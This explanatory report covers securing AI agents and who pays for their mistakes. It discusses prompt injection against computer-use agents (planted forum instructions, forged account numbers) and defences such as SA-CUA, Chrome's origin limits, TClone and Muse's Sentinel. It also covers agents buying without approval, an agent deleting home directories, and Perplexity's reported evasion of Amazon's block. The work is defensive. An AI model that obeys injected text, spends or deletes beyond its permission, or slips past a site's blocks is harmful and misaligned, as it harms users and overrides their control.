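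SA-CUA covers the entire screen, then uncovers the trusted parts, such as the browser's own menus and address bar and the buttons and labels that a website's operator controls. It keeps forum posts, emails and reviews covered. If the system misses something, the agent may lack a button it needs, but hostile text stays hidden.

A language model proposes the rules for each type of page in advance, working from an accessibility tree in which the system has replaced all text with its length. The wording of a hostile post therefore can't influence whether the post stays visible. While the agent works, ordinary code applies the rules and blocks clicks and typing in the covered areas.

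A reading model sees the whole screen and answers the planning model's questions in a fixed form, such as a date or a web address. SA-CUA hides even these answers from the planning model until they pass a test called endorsement. In this test, a trusted component works out what the answer should be without seeing the reading model's answer, and ordinary code then compares the two.

In the researchers' example, a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. If the planning model can confirm from its training that termcolor does this, the name passes. The code could check a colleague's email address against the user's contact book, and Harbour Plumbing's account number would need a similar trusted list. An attacker can make the comparison fail by supplying a false value, but can't get a value they chose accepted.

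Before starting, SA-CUA also checks whether the request describes the values well enough for such a comparison. It would send the request "follow the instructions on screen" back to the user, because accepting it would let anyone who can write on the screen define the task.

### Zero successful attacks and fewer completed tasks

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an ordinary agent and with Foerster's design. In the hostile tasks, they planted instructions or false values on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab, and in the email program Thunderbird. The table shows the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the planning model.

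| | Ordinary agent | CaMeL for computer use | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded: 42 tasks such as commenting on a post | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack succeeded: 65 tasks with hostile steps among genuine ones | 38.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack succeeded: 78 tasks with a false value | 38.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Completed: the 42 commenting tasks | 97.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Completed: the 65 tasks with hostile steps | 98.5% | 27.7% | 81.5% |
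| Completed: the 78 tasks with a false value | 60.3% | 29.5% | 69.2% |
| Completed: 36 harmless desktop tasks | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| Completed: 99 harmless web tasks | 91.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

SA-CUA completed more of the false-value tasks than the ordinary agent because an agent that accepts the attacker's value usually can't complete the user's task. It completed a third to almost half fewer of the harmless tasks than the ordinary agent. Many of these tasks require the agent to act on information that nobody can verify independently. For example, someone who wants the agent to buy a laptop in good condition has to rely on the seller's description.

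CaMeL's score of 8.3% on desktop tasks is only three out of 36, far below the results Foerster's team published. Seip's team used fewer tasks, other models and different instructions, and was testing a competitor's design, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

The zeros depend on whether SA-CUA covers the right things. In 160 hand-labelled screens, it covered all 6,467 untrusted elements that could contain free text. It also covered 56% to 77% of the trusted elements, depending on the model and the type of screen, which helps explain why it fails at so many harmless tasks. An earlier method covers untrusted content and leaves the rest visible. It hid only about 5% of trusted elements on web pages, but exposed 37% to 44% of the untrusted free text when a model did the labelling.

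The researchers also made some generous assumptions, such as treating GitHub as a reliable reference for software even though anyone can publish there. Without that assumption, many of the tasks would have been impossible. SA-CUA protects only against outsiders changing what the agent does. The agent could still reveal private information on its own, so the design would not have kept Shane Mac's bank balances out of Slack.

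In successful runs, SA-CUA used 7.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent, or 4.2 times as many when the system could reuse the unchanging part of its input.

The best models now resist most attacks, so a user might fairly ask whether this design is still worth using. Seip's team gave Claude Opus 5, with its normal safeguards, ten of the team's harder hostile tasks, and the model completed all ten without falling for an attack. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, sending a sales report to an impostor both times. Ten successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, so they can't replace an architectural guarantee. But they make it hard to recommend that ordinary users give up half of their harmless web tasks to get that guarantee.

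### Chrome's limits on websites

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a looser design for the agent in Google's Chrome browser. The planning model still reads web pages, so a page can deceive it. Google limits which websites the agent can use and has a separate model check its actions.

For each task, Chrome is meant to keep two lists of origins, which are roughly website addresses. The agent can only read pages from origins on the read-only list, but it can also click and type on pages from origins on the read-writable list. If a user asks it to order the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocery shop read-writable. A deceived agent then couldn't open the user's bank and copy the balance into the shop's order form. Chrome also hides from the agent any parts of a page that come from unlisted origins, such as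 many advertisements.

A model that doesn't see untrusted web content decides which origins the task requires. Ordinary code also restricts web addresses written by the planning model to known public ones, because an agent could otherwise hide private data in an address and leak it by opening the page.

The checking model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. If it rejects an action, the planning model tries another, and after repeated failures the user can take over. Chrome also prompts the user before the agent visits banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password, or completes a purchase.

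This design is more flexible than CaMeL because the agent can react to pages that nobody anticipated. But an attack can still succeed inside the permitted websites. To pay the plumber, the agent needs access to both the mailbox and the bank. If the account number came from a forged email, the checking model may still approve the payment, because it fits the user's request and nothing shows that the number was forged. The user's confirmation would then be the last protection.

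Google's post gives no figures for attack rates, completion rates or delays, so readers can't judge how much protection the limits provide or how often they interfere with tasks. As of December 2025, Google had started with a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable list, and it said it would adjust the system after seeing how people used it.

### Trying actions on a copy of the desktop

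An agent can also delete a folder by mistake, even when no hostile text is involved. Huang and colleagues designed TClone to let an agent work on a copy of the user's live desktop, including the open windows, running programs and files. The user can continue working in the original, then keep the agent's changes or discard the copy. If GPT-5.6 had been working in such copies when it accidentally deleted home directories, only the copies would have been destroyed.

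Duplicating a whole desktop normally takes too long to do before every risky step. TClone lets the original desktop and its copy share memory and files, duplicating only the parts that one of them changes. It also saves the permanent backup in the background. Tasks finished up to 1.9 times faster than with copies of virtual machines and 1.5 times faster than with CRIU, an existing tool for saving and restoring programs. These figures compare ways of making copies and don't measure how much copying slows an agent down.

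Copying also lets an agent try several approaches at once and keep the best. TClone took about ten seconds to make 16 running copies, while CRIU took more than 50. TClone used about 9 GB of memory, which is a lot for many home computers.

The researchers also measured how much of a computer typical tasks need. An ordinary desktop offers more than 400 system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, and over 100,000 files. People and agents doing OSWorld tasks used roughly a quarter of the system calls and a tiny fraction of the files. TClone therefore records what a person uses in each application and gives the agent's copy access to little else. This can keep the agent from accessing passwords and private folders that the task doesn't involve.

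These recordings are incomplete, because agents also run scripts that people don't use. Installing software or changing system settings needs separate rules. The evaluation measured speed and memory, so it doesn't show how many attacks or mistakes the restrictions would stop. TClone also requires a modified version of Linux, which rules out most people's computers for now.

Discarding a copy of the desktop doesn't undo what the copy did outside the computer. If four copies each submit a restaurant's booking form, the restaurant receives four bookings. TClone closes outside connections when it makes a copy, and a product built on it could restrict the network or ask the user before a copy sends anything out. Summer Yue's emails were on Google's servers, so a copied desktop would have protected them only with a safeguard like these.

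### Muse's virtual machine and Sentinel

Muse combines several of these ideas in a product for the general public. Meta gives each user a virtual machine that stores their data and credentials. Muse and the Sentinel both run on that machine, but Meta separates them at the system level. According to Mathrubhumi, Muse handles surrogate tokens instead of the real credentials. For purchases, SiliconANGLE reports, the payment service Link issues a single-use card number, so Muse never has the user's actual card details.

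When Muse tries to send something out, the Sentinel checks for a permission that covers it and asks the user if there is none. David Singleton of Meta has said that this question goes to the user without passing through the model, so a deceived agent can't reword it.

These limits can stop Muse from contacting a stranger's server without permission, but they can't correct an overly broad permission. In the keyboard sale, Matt Robb had allowed Muse to message buyers, so the Sentinel presumably treated the message containing his address as permitted.

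The protections can also have flaws. Shortly before the launch, Meta fixed an isolation flaw that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases, according to Koebler (2026) in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*. In November 2026, security researchers at NebuSec disclosed more flaws in Muse's protections. Meta had already fixed them, and there were no reports that anyone had exploited them, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*. NebuSec did not demonstrate access to other users' machines, so the separation between customers apparently held in its tests.

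By 2 November, Meta's reward programme had paid outside researchers about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings from more than 630 submissions, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. A company that pays well for reports will receive more of them, so these figures don't show that Muse is less secure than its competitors. Engineers can also repair a specific fault in ordinary code more reliably than they can train a model to reject every deceptive sentence. NebuSec advises makers to keep credentials and private data protected even after an attacker has taken over part of the system.

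## Purchases made without approval: payment limits and who bears the loss

A shopping agent has to be able to spend the user's money, so most products ask for the user's approval before paying. The agent can still run up a bill if the maker put that request at the wrong step in the purchase, or if the user never mentioned a price.

### A swimsuit bought with store credit

Annica Benning, who works in communications in San Francisco, had used Instinct for about a month when it bought her a bikini. She had returned a swimsuit and asked the agent to show her some alternatives from the same website. It sent her a link to approve its choice. According to the Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, she says she never approved it but received an email confirming the order. She couldn't cancel the order and hoped the shop would take the bikini back.

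In Benning's experience, Instinct sends an approval link whenever it uses a credit card. She thinks it could skip the link this time because the shop had given her store credit. This is her explanation, not the company's, but the mistake would be easy to make. A card number is a secret that the harness has to fetch from storage, so a developer may well put the approval step there. Store credit is already in the customer's account at the shop, so the agent only has to press "Place order". If she is right, the approval step covered only card payments and should have covered all spending.

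A card saved with a shop can also let an agent attempt a purchase without approval. In 2025 Amanda Williamson, an AI director at Deloitte in New Zealand, asked Perplexity's agent to order the ingredients for a pavlova, assuming it would ask her to approve the order. The agent tried to buy them without asking, from a supermarket website that had her card on file and required no security code, the NZ Herald reported. The purchase failed because the card had expired.

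A better check would apply when the user becomes bound to pay, whether by card, gift voucher, loyalty points or invoice, and would have to include charges that arise later. Instinct also booked Benning a restaurant table in New York without asking, although it had information showing that she had other plans that night. The booking was free upfront but carried a no-show fee of $50 a head. The restaurant agreed to waive the fee after the agent asked at her request.

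### A speaking slot in Davos

Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco technology startup, told an agent made by Tasklet to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* retells the case from the New York Times. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt gives the agent conflicting instructions, and that his company doesn't recommend using agents for shopping yet.

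The agent did what it was literally asked to do. The request, at least as CBS News describes it, lacked one of the five parts of a permission's scope, the limits. "Get me a speaking slot" doesn't include a price.

A card limit is a poor defence against this kind of mistake, because an agent can accept a fee by email and leave the user with the invoice. To block that, a person or a program has to check outgoing messages for promises to pay. A hard limit works better for ordinary purchases. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, recommends giving the agent a separate bank account with a small balance, according to Kiplinger. If the bank doesn't allow overdrafts, the agent can't spend more than the balance, whatever the model misunderstands.

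### Mandates that record what the user agreed to

A separate account limits total spending but doesn't record what the user wanted. Ordinary payment systems are built on the assumption that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, according to the overview of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). AP2 replaces that assumption with signed permissions called mandates.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and changing the signed text makes it invalid. AP2 also uses hashes, short fingerprints calculated from a text, to link one document to another.

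AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work of a purchase among the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, a credential provider that supplies the payment details, and a "trusted surface", which is a screen that shows the user the terms and obtains approval. This screen must run on ordinary code without a language model, because AP2 treats the agent itself as a potential attacker.

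The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers what it may pay. Each can be open, meaning that it sets limits for a later purchase, or closed, meaning that it applies to one particular basket. If the user isn't present when the agent buys, the purchase works as follows:

1. The agent works out the task and drafts the two open mandates, for example with a list of acceptable shoes, a shop and a maximum amount.
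2. The trusted surface shows the limits to the user, who approves them. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. They should also expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed checkout listing the items and the total.
4. The agent drafts closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key. Both contain the checkout's hash, so they don't work for a different basket.
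5. The credential provider compares the closed Payment Mandate with the user's limits. If everything fits, it releases a payment credential. Otherwise it returns an error.
6. The merchant checks the shop and products against the Checkout Mandate, and its processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout.
7. The merchant and the processor issue signed receipts.

If the user is present, the process is simpler because the trusted surface shows the finished basket and the user approves it directly. In both cases, ordinary code makes the comparisons, so enforcement is deterministic.

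The limits can also cover repeated purchases. AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives examples of a permission for 12 monthly payments and a total budget of $1,000. If each payment were $100, all 12 would cost $1,200, but the credential provider would have to reject the eleventh because the first ten would have used up the budget.

Version 0.2 of AP2 still has weak points. To prevent duplicate orders, it forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but this rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The specification also defines maximum amounts as whole numbers of cents, but one of its examples uses 100.50. A developer who confused the two formats could set a limit a hundred times too high.

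AP2 also lets merchants and payment companies trust a list of agent providers, and a provider on that list can sign in place of the user to confirm the user's approval. That signature is good evidence in a dispute between the user and the merchant, but much weaker evidence if the user says the provider's own screen misrepresented the limits, because the provider produced the signature.

### Shoes under $120

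Suppose a user asks for running shoes "under $120". The agent finds a pair for $115, and the shop adds $12 for shipping, which makes $127. AP2's amount limit applies to the whole payment. The outcome therefore depends on the maximum that the agent wrote into the mandate and the user approved:

| Record | Maximum of $120 | Maximum of $135 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | This shoe from this shop is acceptable | The same |
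| Merchant's signed checkout | Shoes $115, shipping $12, total $127 | The same |
| Closed Payment Mandate | $127, signed by the agent | The same |
| Payment Receipt | Error, because the total exceeds the limit | Success |
| Position in a dispute | No payment, so nothing to refund | The agent stayed within the approved limit |

An agent might sensibly choose $135 to leave room for shipping. But a user who approved that figure without much thought, as Yan's participants often did with their prompts, would have trouble proving that the limit was $120. The mandates don't have to contain the user's original sentence, so it may survive only in the chat record held by the agent's maker. AP2 also doesn't specify how the agent should turn a sentence into limits.

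With a maximum of $120 including shipping, a user who meant the price of the shoes alone could miss out on a pair they wanted. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* can limit the shop and the products but has no price limit for individual items, although developers can add new types of limit. The simplest remedy is for the trusted surface to show "$120 including shipping" and let the user correct it.

If the payment of $127 went through despite a signed maximum of $120, the records would show that the credential provider should have refused it. Assembling this evidence may take some effort, because the bank or card network may hold the Payment Mandate, with the amount and the shop, while the merchant or the agent has the details of the shoes. AP2 does not yet define an automatic way to retrieve those details, and it doesn't determine who has to pay.

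### The card networks' schemes in late 2026

The large card networks are building similar systems. All of them replace the card number with a token, a substitute number whose use the network can restrict, but some have made more progress than others on recording the customer's instructions.

| | Visa | Mastercard | American Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | Intelligent Commerce | Agent Pay | Agentic Commerce Experiences |
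| Record of the instruction | More data attached to payment tokens | Verifiable Intent | Intent ID and Proof of Intent Token |
| Limits | Amount, approval steps, approved shops | Permitted purchases and amounts, in the product for businesses | Amount, shop, product, expiry date |
| Status | Announced for ChatGPT in June 2026; wider tests with merchants in November | Live purchase of a coffee announced in November 2026 | Framework published in October 2026, with no live integrations |
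| Agent errors | Existing dispute rules | A shared record for use in disputes | Promise to cover some of them |

Visa's chief product officer, Jack Forestell, gave the example of a customer who asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026). In a dispute, Visa would still check whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Forestell acknowledged that the answer to both could be yes while "something happened in the middle". Visa is changing its tokens and the data it collects to prevent such cases, but he didn't say who would bear the loss when they occur.

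Visa also has to help merchants recognise legitimate agents. In June 2026 it announced a directory of agents and merchants it has verified (Visa, 2026). On 18 November it opened its test programme to merchants and payment processors, with more than 140 participants.

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and aligned it with AP2. Verifiable Intent links the customer's identity, instructions and purchase in one record that customers, merchants and card issuers can consult, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*. In the purchase announced in November, an agent bought a coffee under instructions the customer had given in advance. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* also describes a Singapore pilot in which a business set spending limits for its agent and Mastercard's system enforced them at payment.

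These records help only if the agent uses the scheme. An agent that types a saved card number into a web form looks like the customer to the bank. Mastercard has therefore begun US testing of a score that estimates how likely it is that an agent started a transaction, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard adds AI agent trust services to Agent Pay*.

A signed record also can't contain requirements that the agent never discovered. In November 2026, Visa tested 22 models on 15 shopping tasks in which the customer did not state every need at first. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, and 54% of the failed runs ended in a purchase. These purchases occurred in about 23% of all runs, but some may have suited the customer, because Visa also counted a run as failed if the model asked too few questions. The tests did not include checkout or payment. The results suggest that a mandate could often accurately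 record an incomplete request.

### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

American Express went further than its competitors in April 2026 by promising to protect customers from charges caused by an agent's mistake. The promise was for the future, and ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reported in October that the full terms were still to come. The conditions in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* are fairly strict:

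- The customer must use a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent must be registered with the company and connected to its system.
- American Express must have received the customer's authenticated instructions from the agent.
- The purchase must deviate from those instructions.
- The customer must first try to return the purchase, where possible.

A successful claim covers the full amount and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error. American Express may refuse a claim if the instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" or a "really nice" product. It can also change the terms at any time.

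In the shoe example, a customer charged $127 might have a claim if they had approved a maximum of $120, but not if they had approved $135, since the purchase would then have matched the instructions. The scheme would not cover Benning's store credit because there was no card charge.

The protection may cover few cases if the company's other safeguard works. Under the framework published in October, American Express receives the instructions before the agent buys anything and can compare them with the purchase. Hannah Bozian of American Express gave the example of an agent that is supposed to buy white Nike shoes but sends the order to Adidas. The system would block the purchase before it was complete, according to Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026). Errors that a computer can measure should then seldom result in a charge, but American Express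 may decline to cover the vaguer ones that get through. The protection would still be valuable for a mistake that isn't visible at payment, such as the wrong size.

American Express also says it will protect merchants from having to return the money when the agent was at fault (Musat, 2026, *American Express’s ACE Developer Kit*). If neither the customer nor the merchant pays, the loss falls on American Express or on whoever it can recover the money from, presumably the agent's maker. American Express would treat a purchase by a hijacked agent as fraud instead of agent error.

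### US rules on cards and bank transfers

Outside such a programme, the customer has to rely on general law. Under the US Truth in Lending Act, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority arises when the cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone may act for the cardholder.

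The official commentary on Regulation Z, which implements the act, deals with a very similar situation. If a cardholder gives the card to a relative or colleague who spends more than agreed, the cardholder is liable until they tell the issuer that this person may no longer use it.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and transfers from consumers' bank accounts. Someone who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing the loss owes at most $50, and someone who reports it later can owe $500 or more. But the act's definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes payments by anyone the customer gave the card, code or other means of access. The exclusion ends when the customer notifies the bank. A user who disconnects a misbehaving agent should therefore also tell the bank, because a message to the agent's maker doesn't count as notice.

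Both laws were written with people in mind, and a language model is not legally a person. A bank could still argue that the customer bears the loss because the company running the agent is a person under Regulation E, which implements the transfer act and includes organisations in its definition of a person. It could also reach that result by arguing that the agent is only a tool, so the customer made the payment.

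It is less clear whether a payment counts as unauthorised after prompt injection. The commentary on both regulations treats a payment as unauthorised if someone obtained the card from the customer by fraud. An attacker who deceives an agent may never obtain the card, because the agent makes the payment. The wording for credit cards is more helpful because it also mentions transactions otherwise initiated through fraud.

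Cardholders can dispute a charge if the shop did not deliver the goods as agreed. This helps if the shop sends the wrong shoes, but not if the agent orders the wrong pair and the shop sends it. Neither law would have given Benning a refund, because store credit is not a credit card or a bank account.

### Contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, addresses whether the user is bound by the purchase. It defines an electronic agent as a program that can act without a person reviewing each step. Under Section 14, these programs can form contracts with each other even if nobody was aware of what they did. They can also form contracts with people, so an agent's email to a conference organiser could bind its user, though a contract for a conference in Davos might fall under Swiss law instead.

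Under Section 10, someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can cancel the resulting transaction if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The person must promptly report the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them.

The drafters were thinking of a customer who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website, but in the shoe example the customer's own agent made the mistake. A lawyer could argue that the error is still the customer's, because the official comments treat an electronic agent as its user's tool and attribute its actions to the user. Even if a court accepted this argument, many online shops show a review page before the final click. The agent could have corrected the order there, although the user never saw the page.

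### Consent and refunds in Europe

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank or other payment provider. If the customer denies authorising a payment, the provider's record that someone used the card doesn't necessarily prove that they did. The provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most €50 of the loss unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 are similar, with a maximum of £35.

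A customer who had agreed that an agent's instructions count as consent would have a much weaker case. The bank could also argue that giving the agent a bank password was grossly negligent, since customers must keep their security details safe.

EU authentication rules are also similar to AP2. For an online payment that requires strong authentication, the approval must be tied to a specific amount and recipient, so approval of €120 can't authorise €127. A customer who instead agrees in advance to a later charge through the merchant, without fixing the amount, can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the charge was more than they could reasonably expect. Twelve euros of shipping would be unlikely to qualify, but a €30,000 fee probably would if a consumer had paid it under such an agreement.

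For most online shopping, the right to change one's mind is more useful than either rule. Consumers in the EU and the UK can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. The shoe buyer would recover the price and the standard delivery charge, but might have to pay for the return. Benning could have sent back the bikini, provided she hadn't broken a hygiene seal. The right doesn't cover some purchases, such as hotel rooms for specific dates.

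### Authorising an agent and authorising a purchase

Painter told Kiplinger that banks regard an agent's purchases as the customer's responsibility once the customer has authorised it to act. Kiplinger compares this to lending someone a credit card. Painter does not speak for a bank, and his company sells identity checks, but the American rules on relatives and colleagues support his argument. Holding the customer responsible is also fair to the shop, which received a valid order and cannot know what the customer told the agent.

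Visa took a similar but more cautious position in 2025, telling the NZ Herald that storing payment details and enrolling in an AI service "may be considered consent for future purchases". Someone still had to show that the cardholder had authorised the transaction and received the goods, and the usual protection against genuinely unauthorised payments still applied.

The opposing argument is that users authorise only the task they asked for. Benning had asked to see alternatives and had not agreed to buy one. Chargebacks911, a company that handles payment disputes, argues that existing dispute rules assume a person decided to make the purchase. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* reports that the company considers this assumption wrong when an agent acts later within limits the customer set. Chargebacks911 recommends recording the permission when the customer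 gives it, and sells a system that does so.

Mandates make part of this disagreement easier to settle. If the user signed a limit of $120, a payment of $127 was outside the permission, and the company that should have checked it has little excuse. A payment within the limits is harder to contest, even if the user dislikes what the agent bought. But if the agent misunderstood the request and drafted the wrong limits, the mandate makes a mistake by the agent's maker look like the user's decision.

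The banks' argument also concerns only the bank, the shop and the customer. It doesn't justify the agent's maker keeping the customer's money, since the maker decides when the agent has to ask for approval. Benning says Instinct sent her an approval link and then bought the bikini without waiting for her answer. She has a good argument that its maker should pay for that, but she would have to pursue the company directly, without the refund procedures for disputed card payments.

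## Amazon v. Perplexity and the Doubao phone: when a website or app refuses the agent

Annica Benning's dispute over the bikini was with the agent's maker, since the shop had accepted the order. Amazon, however, does not want orders from other companies' agents, even when its customers want to use them. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can shop in the user's own Amazon account. Amazon had forbidden this but the users had agreed to it, so American courts had to consider whether the user's permission is enough. A month later, popular apps in China locked out a phone assistant made by ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, without going to court.

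### What Amazon accused Perplexity of

Amazon says it told Perplexity that agents must act openly in its store and that it did not permit Comet there. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint alleges that a Perplexity executive replied that Comet was not "agentic", although the company advertised it that way. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier, and it says Perplexity released an update that got past it within 24 hours. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September and filed suit on 4 November.

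Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome. Every browser sends websites a user-agent string, a short text that names the browser. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. The Chrome label alone is weak evidence of deception, because Comet shares Chrome's open-source code, and other browsers built on that code also identify themselves as Chrome. The August update would be much stronger evidence if Amazon can prove its account, which has not yet been tested at trial.

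### Whose permission counts

Amazon relied on two laws against hacking, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 and a similar California statute. Both allow criminal penalties as well as lawsuits by victims. To win its federal claim, Amazon has to prove that:

1. Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers.
2. Perplexity had no authorization to do so, or exceeded it.
3. Perplexity obtained information from those computers.
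4. Amazon suffered a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

The user's consent is most obviously relevant to the second point. Comet worked in accounts whose owners had logged in and asked for its help, and it did not guess or steal a password.

The most important precedent on this point is Facebook's case against Power Ventures, which ran a website that let people see their accounts on several social networks in one place. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power switched to other addresses and continued with its users' permission. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough for liability under the CFAA, but that Power had no authorization once it had received the letter. The judges compared Power to someone who has the key to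 a friend's safe deposit box and is thrown out of the bank for bringing a shotgun. The friend's permission doesn't entitle him to return.

Two later cases narrowed the statute without settling this point. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who may look at certain information does not violate the CFAA by looking at it for an improper purpose. In *hiQ* (2022), the Ninth Circuit allowed a company to collect public LinkedIn profiles because anyone could view them. Amazon's customer accounts require a password, but Comet's users had valid ones.

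Judge Maxine Chesney followed the *Power Ventures* decision and, on 9 March 2026, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as Search Engine Journal quotes her order. The injunction barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's website and required the company to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet. Chesney considered it a close question, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

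The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### The appeals court asks who "accesses" the website

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. It ruled on the first of the four points, access, so it did not have to decide whether a user's permission outweighs a website's refusal.

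The judges looked at how Comet works. When a user asks for a product, the agent takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The user's browser then makes the request to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, a word that covers people and companies but not software. The judges concluded that the agent is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon. They distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court there had assumed, without much analysis, that Power itself had accessed Facebook's servers. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in favour of the accused. Under Amazon's interpretation, ordinary people might have committed a crime by using an AI browser.

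This reasoning protects users from an alarming result, but it depends heavily on the route the data takes. Perplexity's servers control where Comet clicks, so Perplexity is arguably accessing Amazon remotely. Eric Goldman, a law professor, compares the case to a 2007 dispute in his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In that dispute, a company named RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce concert tickets and helped them avoid being blocked. Ticketmaster won against RMG, not just against the brokers. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what an agent's maker does for its users and to hold the maker responsible if it does too much, though nobody yet knows where that limit is.

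The reasoning may also offer less protection to agents that run in the cloud, such as Muse, because a machine run for the agent's maker contacts the shop. Ropes & Gray warn that the result could differ if the agent communicates directly with another company's servers. Under this ruling, the legality of the same purchase might depend on where the browser runs, which would be odd.

The judges stressed that they were not setting general rules for AI agents. They left other claims open and noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

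### The case in December 2026

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Constantin (2026) reported on 21 September, in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, that Amazon had then amended its complaint to accuse Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. She observes that Amazon now relied more on contract law than on hacking law.

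*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable. Such a claim could get around the Ninth Circuit's objection, because an employee who logs in to Amazon is a person, not a tool. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the court had dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. If the assistant on those devices reaches Amazon through Perplexity's servers, the August ruling would not protect it in the same way.

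Perplexity has therefore defeated the injunction but still faces the lawsuit. Comet's users are at risk too, because the ruling treats them as the ones who access the website, and Amazon's terms forbid them to do so with an outside agent. Amazon could close their accounts or, in theory, sue them for breach of contract. A company that advertises its agent for shopping on Amazon should tell customers about these risks.

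### The agent compared with a human assistant

In a statement in Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity argues that an agent acts on the user's behalf, not for Perplexity or Amazon, and that companies have no right to discriminate against people because of the AI they choose. Amazon replies that Perplexity may not enter where Amazon has told it to stay out. It compares outside shopping agents to food delivery apps, which need the restaurants' agreement.

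Suppose an executive lets a human assistant order printer paper through her Amazon account. The assistant may ignore every advertisement and check the price elsewhere first. Perplexity suspects that this is Amazon's real complaint, since agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personal recommendations and give customers a worse shopping experience. But a customer who sends an assistant has chosen to do without the recommendations, so the comparison with a human assistant clearly favours Perplexity on this point.

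The comparison with a human assistant is less favourable to Perplexity on identification. Someone who shops for an employer doesn't usually have to say so at the till. But if the shop had told the assistant to stay away and the assistant came back in disguise, few people would side with the assistant. Perplexity did something similar if Amazon's account of the August update is correct. Perplexity can answer that Amazon wanted the agent to identify itself so that Amazon could block it. If agents lose access when they identify themselves, developers have an incentive to disguise them.

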